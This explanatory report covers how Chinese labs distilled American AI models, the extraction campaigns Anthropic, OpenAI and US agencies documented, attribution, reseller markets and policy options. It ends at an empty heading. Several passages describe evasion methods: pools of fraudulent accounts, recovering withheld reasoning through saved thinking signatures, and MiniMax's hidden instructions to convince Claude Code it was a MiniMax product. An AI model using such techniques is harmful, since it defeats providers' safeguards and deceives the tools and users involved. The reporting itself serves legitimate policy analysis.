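# US leverage over Chinese AI development and the distillation of American models

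## What distillation is and what US policy is trying to change

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies everywhere use it, most often to make cheaper versions of their own products. It became a dispute between governments because Chinese developers have trained models on answers from American systems whose owners restrict that use. US agencies call this industrial-scale extraction, while Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. The US government has since used or considered countermeasures ranging from customer checks to financial sanctions.

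### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to make the tokens in some body of text more probable.

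In distillation, that body of text comes from the teacher. A developer sends prompts to the teacher, stores the answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train a version of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Once the answers are stored, the developer can reuse them without querying OpenAI's models again.

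Distillation is older than chatbots, and *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces it to 2006 work by Bucilua and colleagues. The name and the classic form come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The three Google researchers wanted to compress large networks into ones small enough to serve many users. They noticed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information that an ordinary label, such as "BMW", does not. A network that sorts pictures may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

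Their method therefore trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. A network first computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over every possible answer $j$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.3 percent, 0.7 percent and almost nothing. At a temperature of 5 they are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the ranking of the wrong answers becomes large enough for the student to learn from. The student's training then minimizes

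$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for answer $i$, $q_i$ is the student's, both at the same temperature, and log is the natural logarithm. $L$ is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. In a language model, the sum covers the whole vocabulary at every position in the text.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the large network's probabilities on other digits.

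A customer of a US AI company cannot normally do any of this. The customer reaches the model through an API, the interface through which software sends requests and the provider bills for them, and the API typically returns text without the full set of probabilities behind it. As *SODA* (2026) notes of models such as GPT-5 and Claude, a would-be distiller has only the generated text to work with. The usual substitute is ordinary next-token training on the teacher's answers, which *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) writes in this form:

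$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$Q$ is the collection of stored pairs, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the teacher's answer to it. $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student would write exactly $y$ after reading $x$. That probability is a product, one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

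with $y_t$ the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before it. If the student gives a 1 percent chance to the token the teacher wrote, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 50 percent it adds 0.7. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the total down, which is the same as making the teacher's answers more likely.

Each answer teaches the student less when developers distill through an API, because the student sees the token the teacher chose but nothing about the alternatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this loss as the drawback of the approach. Developers can make up part of it by collecting reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, which give the student many intermediate steps to imitate. They can also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Some specialists would keep the word "distillation"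 for the 2015 method, but common usage in Washington and Beijing also includes distilling through an API.

### What passes to the student and what does not

A student can learn a good deal, depending on its size and the task. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, compares R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with smaller Qwen models distilled from it. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scores 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9 percent. On MATH, an easier test, even the smallest student scores 83.9 percent, compared with R1's 97.3 percent. These scores may overstate the students' ability, because a distilled model can do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere, particularly where it has to recall facts.

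Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's parameters, its training data, or the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. Epoch AI expects labs with less computing power to need that infrastructure anyway if their models are to reason well across many settings. Distillation also does not supply the chips needed to run the student. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign actors cannot replicate the full capabilities of US models but can sell similar ones for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). US officials and companies also worry about safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's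 protections against uses such as cyberattacks.

The same Anthropic post calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading labs routinely distill their own models to give customers smaller, cheaper versions. A company distilling its own model has the probabilities and can use the 2015 method in full. The disputed practice is distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks such terms or the provider's access rules. An extraction campaign is an organized effort to collect outputs in bulk for training. Neither label establishes whether anyone has broken a law, and AsiaOne states that distillation itself is not illegal.

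### The companies, the agencies and the events so far

The American models at issue are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. US agencies have named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (also called Zhipu, maker of GLM), MiniMax and StepFun. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters.

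Several parts of the US government share responsibility for responding to distillation. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI publish warnings and technical advice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled US goods, software or technology without a license. The Treasury can freeze assets, and the State Department handles diplomacy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios heads, has set out the administration's general position.

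- On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model.
- On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running extraction campaigns against Claude.
- In late April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to identify and sanction those responsible for such campaigns, and Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information with US companies and exploring penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* covers both steps.
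- In June 2026 Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration held off, to avoid friction with Beijing.
- In July 2026 Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and came away without concrete commitments.
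- In September 2026 the three security agencies named the six companies in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).
- In October 2026 Anthropic introduced new technical safeguards. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had still put no company on the Entity List over distillation.
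- On 19 November 2026 a Commerce rule took effect that requires licenses for large-scale Chinese use of advanced US chips in data centers abroad. A day later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models.
- On 3 December 2026 Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models.

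### Two goals that US policy tends to merge

One aim of these measures is to stop unauthorized distillation by getting particular companies to give up false accounts and bulk collection of model outputs. The other is to slow Chinese AI development as a whole, whether or not it depends on distillation. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese labs defeat the purpose of export controls, and that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips, so limiting chips serves both aims.

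The US could also achieve one of these aims without achieving another. A Chinese lab could stop distilling and keep improving. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If those two are right, ending distillation completely would leave much of China's progress in place. Chip limits may slow a lab while making distillation more attractive to it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

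The choice of goal also affects what Washington can bargain with. Leverage here means the ability to change what Chinese companies or Beijing do, with drawbacks Washington is willing to accept. A Just Security article interprets the April bill and the Kratsios memo as attempts to change the labs' behavior, and argues that the threat gets its force from the administration's discretion. If the labs end their campaigns and offer commitments that outsiders can verify, the administration can decline to escalate. The article concedes that skeptics doubt the threats will ever lead to action. Such a bargain fits only the first goal, changing the labs' behavior. A lab has little to offer in return for relief from a policy meant to keep it behind, and if it expects the chip limits to stay whatever it does, a promise of leniency on distillation is worth less to it.

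### Four yardsticks for a material change

Officials and companies can present almost any action as a success, so it helps to define success beforehand. The volume of data extracted is relevant to the first goal. The time between Chinese releases, how far Chinese models lag behind US models, and the cost of development are relevant to the second. A change in these measures is material if it exceeds their ordinary variation and is large enough to affect what a lab can build.

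The number of tokens Chinese labs obtain from American models is the most direct measure of distillation and the easiest to misread. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion were enough to distill R1 into smaller models. On those estimates, a 90% cut would still leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, more than twice what distilling R1 took, though a broader set of skills would presumably take more. A cut is therefore material only if it leaves a lab with too little to train on. US providers are the only ones who can count this traffic, and they count only what they detect, so a fall in the reported volume may mean that distillers have become better at hiding.

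Time between releases is easier for outsiders to see. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, one of the sources said. A doubled interval would clearly be material, but measuring it depends on what qualifies as a major release. In the timeline of key open-weight models in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 are already a year apart, and Moonshot released an intermediate model, Kimi K2 Thinking, between them. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on an older and smaller base, so someone counting releases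 would have seen no delay.

The lag behind US models is usually measured in time. Raschka counts the days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by the best proprietary models. Epoch AI, using an index of many benchmarks, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A shift of a month or two within that range is weak evidence that a policy worked. The lag also depends on which models and skills are compared. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking skills alone. Even if nothing changes in China, the measured gap widens when US labs speed up and narrows when they keep their best models unreleased.

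Pressure on Chinese labs may show first in their costs, since a lab can often keep its schedule by spending more. The Business Times says the new measures put at risk a key Chinese advantage, the ability to build competitive models at substantially lower cost. Resources already differ widely, with Anthropic alone spending more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, by Epoch AI's figures. Reliable cost figures for individual models are scarce. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million became famous as proof of Chinese efficiency, but the NSA, CISA and FBI call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that, they say, DeepSeek extracted from American models. Higher costs would matter if they forced a lab to train smaller models, release fewer of them or give up its low prices.

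## The documented campaigns against US models

Most of what the public knows about extraction campaigns comes from the companies whose models Chinese labs queried. US agencies have since published accusations too, some more specific than the companies'. The companies and agencies agree that Chinese labs collected outputs on a large scale, but they sometimes differ on which labs did it and which American models they used. Outsiders can check little of the evidence.

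### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other US labs, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defenses. The company had been raising the issue privately since shortly after R1 came out, but it released this memo publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Google also reported an attack on Gemini that month, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries.

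Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published figures for individual labs. It reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is roughly one request and its answer). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the name most Americans would recognize, for over 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total.

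The labs wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek prompted it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and to grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also collected inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot concentrated on coding, computer vision and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps using software tools. MiniMax targeted agentic coding, and Anthropic caught its campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

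The next figures, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), were much larger. The report covers seven labs: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax, the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime. It gives totals for five of them. Each daily average below is the total divided by the number of days in its period.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
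|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign is the largest Anthropic has measured. A fixed prompt in each request made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering, and Alibaba turned the results into training examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

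Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Both labs also found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic withholds. Claude returns a coded reference to its full reasoning, called a thinking signature, which the API can look up later in the conversation. The labs saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

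These practices make the totals harder to interpret, because an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Moonshot kept at least some of the relayed conversations, but others may only have served a customer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure. The totals can also miss conversations that a lab buys from someone else, as SenseTime did, because these don't appear as that lab's traffic. DeepSeek's figure for two weeks of July was about 80 times its February total, probably because of some mixture of more collection, relayed customer conversations and better detection.

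### How a provider ties traffic to a lab

Chinese labs cannot buy Claude openly, so they use resellers and false identities. A single account usually reveals little about who is behind it, so attribution starts with grouping accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times, as if someone were spreading one workload across them.

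The provider then has to connect the group to a company. It can compare network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched metadata from other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked traffic to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing of that traffic against the company's public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

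These clues vary in strength. Metadata that leads to a named employee is hard to explain innocently, although it does not show who approved the work. Timing is weak evidence by itself, since any lab about to launch a coding model will be busy with coding tasks. The biggest problem is that labs share resellers with other customers. One proxy network in the February report ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In the later investigation, Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider can therefore be right that a lab used a pool of accounts and still wrongly attribute some other customers' requests to that lab.

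Showing that a lab trained a particular model on what it collected is even harder, because training takes place on the lab's own computers. But a few labs also used Claude for the training work. SenseTime had it write the distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu had it filter and score training data. Anthropic can see the purpose of such requests from their content, but in other cases it has to infer the purpose from the form of the prompts and the timing of releases.

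Anthropic describes its attributions in both reports as "high confidence". It has shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, but has given the public only a summary of the evidence, not the logs. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in how the findings are received. Even so, the case that these labs ran organized campaigns looks strong, because the clues are specific and OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek. The exact totals are less certain, and claims about what went into a given Chinese model are even less so.

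### The advisory of 8 September

The joint advisory makes many claims of that last kind. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, and they list teacher models and skills company by company:

- DeepSeek took material on legal tasks, writing, question answering and agentic functions for R1 and V3.
- Moonshot took software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning data, using GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.
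- Alibaba sought better software engineering, customer service dialogue and image and character creation in late 2025.
- MiniMax distilled reasoning and software engineering for its M2 model. It also used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun worked on the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026.
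- Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026, as Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, also reports.

The advisory's list partly overlaps with the one in Anthropic's September report. It includes StepFun, which the report does not, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. The two lists are compatible because the agencies also cover GPT, Gemini and Grok, and each side may have seen campaigns that the other did not.

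The dates in the DeepSeek entry are a more serious problem. The agencies name twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek became famous for V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released the following month. At least eight of the twelve American models did not exist then, so they cannot have contributed to either release. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews that spring, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

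The claim could still be true of later versions, because DeepSeek kept using the names. It updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 that December. GPT-5 could have contributed to V3.2 but not to any version of R1. The advisory also dates all this distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is too early for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one entry. But the entry supports their criticism of DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost less than it seems to, because that figure is for the original V3. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could account for data costs missing from that figure.

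Moonshot's entry includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as an open-weight model under a permissive license. Moonshot could have downloaded it and used its outputs without creating any false accounts. The agencies therefore seem to have listed every American model they believe Moonshot learned from, whether or not Moonshot broke any rules in the process.

The agencies are careful about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, uses "likely" for a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies followed that standard, they leave a substantial chance that the government did not know. Awareness of a campaign also falls well short of ordering or paying for it. The distinction affects what Washington can reasonably demand, because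 Beijing could more easily stop tolerating a practice than give up a program of its own. The agencies make a bolder claim about the companies, calling distillation the core of their AI development, but a count of exchanges cannot establish that.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 led to the most public dispute over a single model. In an April 2026 memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios had accused foreign actors in general, mostly based in China. On 22 July, about a week after K3 came out, he named Moonshot. He alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a heist. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official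 accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

Moonshot had already denied a version of the charge on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3's gains came from original architecture and not from copying existing models, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Huang pointed to an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, which he said lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. Moonshot also says structural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. The denial does not fully answer the accusation, because all of this could be true of a model that had also trained on some of Claude's answers.

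*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sharper reply that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made after Kratsios spoke. Xian wrote sarcastically that since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Several AI experts also called the accusation political or reckless, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

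The 15 days do not include Fable's first release. Anthropic had launched the model by 9 June, then suspended access and later restored it. Vector Engineering Lab, a minor source, says Anthropic withdrew it three days after launch and attributes the withdrawal to an export control directive. K3's release date is also slightly uncertain. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) covered the release on 16 July, while the Chinese report places it in the early hours of 17 July, Beijing time. On these dates, the two launches were at least five weeks apart, and customers had access to Fable for about 18 days of that period.

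That is too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but a lab can add a teacher model's answers in the last stages of training, when its own model has already learned most of what it knows. MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its collection to a new Claude model. Fable's outputs could therefore have improved K3 late in its training, though they could not have been its foundation. Outside analysts disagree about how much they contributed. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi writes that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", clearly played a part but is far from the whole explanation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says closed American models contributed to a relatively small degree at most.

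Anthropic's findings make it harder to accept the agencies' September statement that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3. Anthropic reported the same month that the campaigns it attributes to Chinese labs targeted Opus, the class of Claude models just below Fable in capability, and that the vast majority of Moonshot's relayed requests went to Opus. The lab it described as trying to distill Fable was Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot may have asked for Fable and often received Opus, because Anthropic set Fable up to pass any request it flags as distillation to Claude Opus 4.8. The agencies may also have unpublished evidence. Until they publish any, the charge that Moonshot collected answers from Opus in bulk is better supported, and Fable's role in K3 remains unproven.

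### What Alibaba's campaign would cost at list price

Counts of exchanges say little about money, so it is worth converting the largest of them. Anthropic bills separately for the text a customer sends and the text Claude returns. For $N$ exchanges, the cost in dollars is

$$C = N \times \frac{t_{in}\,p_{in} + t_{out}\,p_{out}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $t_{in}$ and $t_{out}$ are the average numbers of tokens sent and returned per exchange, and $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the prices per million tokens. Alibaba targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens in and $25 out. Kilo gives prices for a faster mode of both models that imply the same rates for 4.7.

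Estimating the cost of Alibaba's campaign requires assuming how long each exchange was. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. Spread over the 13 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report, that is about 7,700 tokens per answer. If Alibaba's answers were as long and its prompts averaged 2,000 tokens, its 151 million exchanges would have returned about 1.16 trillion tokens, at a cost of $29 million. The prompts would add $1.5 million, for a total of roughly $31 million.

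The estimate depends heavily on answer length. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the total falls to about $5 million. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 uses about 120,000 output tokens per coding task at its highest reasoning setting. If every exchange had been that long, the bill would have been about $455 million. That is an extreme ceiling, and the true figure must be far lower, because a coding task normally takes many exchanges. Prompt length matters less. Raising prompts to 20,000 tokens, which is plausible for agentic work, adds about $14 million before any discount for repeated text.

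A bill of $31 million is more than five times DeepSeek's published training cost for V3, but a lab with narrower aims needs much less data. The 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distill R1 into smaller models would cost $100,000 at Opus prices, and MiniMax's 100 billion would cost $2.5 million. Raising prices would therefore do little to stop a determined lab, even one that paid in full, and many do not. Anthropic found fake accounts running on stolen payment cards and API keys, and the NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

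## Resellers and the trade in conversation logs

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in China, so people there buy it from resellers. The typical reseller, which Chinese developers call a transfer station, runs a server outside China. It sends each customer's request to the American model from an account it controls, then passes back the answer. The provider sees the reseller's account and server instead of the customer's, and the reseller can read the whole conversation. Chinese labs ran extraction campaigns through these services, which also serve a much larger number of ordinary users.

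### Buyers, sellers and the size of the trade

Programmers are the most visible buyers. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers at several Chinese tech companies who preferred Claude to Chinese models for coding and were eager to try each new release. Qian's May 2026 study of the market, *how to buy cheap claude tokens in*, adds students, hobbyists and businesses that route internal work through a reseller. Researchers also buy from unofficial services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, whose authors mostly worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

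A House committee report from April 2026 names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University as customers, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*. Part of that list may come from advertising, because one big operator claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS. The biggest companies may not need a reseller. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) covers reports that Ant Group and ByteDance reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

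The sellers specialize, and Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. Some collect accounts in bulk, others handle payments or get accounts through identity checks, and the transfer station connects customers to the pooled accounts. Small retailers then buy access wholesale and resell it on shopping sites such as Taobao. More ambitious resellers register shell companies abroad, including in the United States, to get enterprise contracts from Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

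Aggregators such as OpenRouter, by contrast, openly offer many companies' models through one connection at standard rates. They still make customers harder to trace, because the model's provider sees a request from the aggregator. A customer can also spread work across several providers so that each sees only part of it. CNAS notes that the aggregator knows who the customer is but has no obligation to tell anyone.

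Nobody has published a total for the trade, and the available counts measure different things. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. National estimates range from thousands of sellers to tens of thousands. ASIS reports that the top Taobao listings show 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases, and that developers have copied two public repositories of relay software about 11,000 times. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) gives the number of servers as 80,000 in the headline and over 10,800 in the summary. Some developers run the same software for themselves, so not every server belongs to a business. These counts show that the market is large, but they are not enough to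 estimate its revenue or the number of tokens it handles.

### Why access costs so little

Resellers usually charge one yuan for tokens officially priced at one dollar, a discount of 86 percent at about seven yuan to the dollar. Qian gives a range of 70 to 90 percent. Resellers achieve part of this saving by collecting the free credit given to new accounts, exploiting educational and corporate discounts, and dividing flat-rate subscriptions among many users. At one yuan per dollar, a reseller recovers the cost of a $200 monthly subscription if its users together consume tokens worth $1,400 at the official price. Some accounts run on stolen payment cards and cost the reseller almost nothing.

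Resellers can also cheat their customers by substituting a cheaper model or overstating how many tokens a request used. Zhang and colleagues audited three of their 17 services in depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 percent of the questions in a medical test correctly when they queried it through Google, but only about 37 percent through the three resellers. They also tested 24 model offerings with fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of different models, and 11 failed. Fingerprinting can only estimate the probability that a model was substituted, and the results are weak evidence about the 14 services that the team did not audit.

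A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found similar problems. Seven of the ten that undercut official prices gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, chance could explain the gap (p = 0.07). Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At $5 per million tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, an extra 60,000 would add 30 cents to a request. The team chose services with English websites that accept cards or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States, so resellers serving mainly Chinese customers may behave better or worse.

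These discounts could also make a lab's own campaign much cheaper. At one yuan per dollar, the tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude would cost about $360,000 instead of $2.5 million. However, the lab would have to check the answers it received, because a reseller could substitute a weaker model.

### How ordinary use becomes training data

A reseller can read and save its customers' conversations even when they are encrypted in transit. Encryption protects the text between the customer and the reseller, and again between the reseller and the provider, but the reseller's server handles it in readable form. A saved log of a coding session may contain the customer's code, the model's proposals, the errors that followed and the version that finally worked. Qian considers such logs ideal for training because a real engineer has in effect checked the answers.

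A small reseller could quickly collect a useful amount of data. Suppose 1,000 customers each make 50 requests a day and the answers average 7,700 tokens, the length implied by the MiniMax figures. The reseller would collect 385 million tokens a day, and in 11 days it would have the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distill R1. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, it would need 80 days. A buyer would then have to discard much of the data, because customers don't choose their questions to suit a lab's training needs.

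In May 2026 it was still unclear whether anyone was selling logs systematically. Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offered access only to attract customers and made their real profit from the logs, but she could not verify this. Datasets of Claude's reasoning were circulating publicly with no clear source. In June China's Ministry of State Security cautioned developers about the resellers amid fears of privacy breaches and illicit data trading (Jiang 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

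Anthropic's September report documented a sale to SenseTime, whose training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through intermediaries, such as third-party apps and routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them. Anthropic also found that MiniMax had built a reseller through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations for training. That is plausible, though a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because customers can easily get them elsewhere.

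Outsiders have little chance of measuring this trade. A reseller can return every answer unaltered and still keep a copy, so Wu and colleagues say their tests could not detect whether conversations were stored. Providers also struggle to detect the trade, because a conversation that a reseller later sells looks like any other customer's, whereas a campaign run by a lab has patterns they can look for. Anthropic may have learned of SenseTime's purchases only because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software. One confirmed buyer and one suspected collector are evidence that the trade exists, but not of how much Chinese labs depend on it.

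### The argument that Washington lacks leverage

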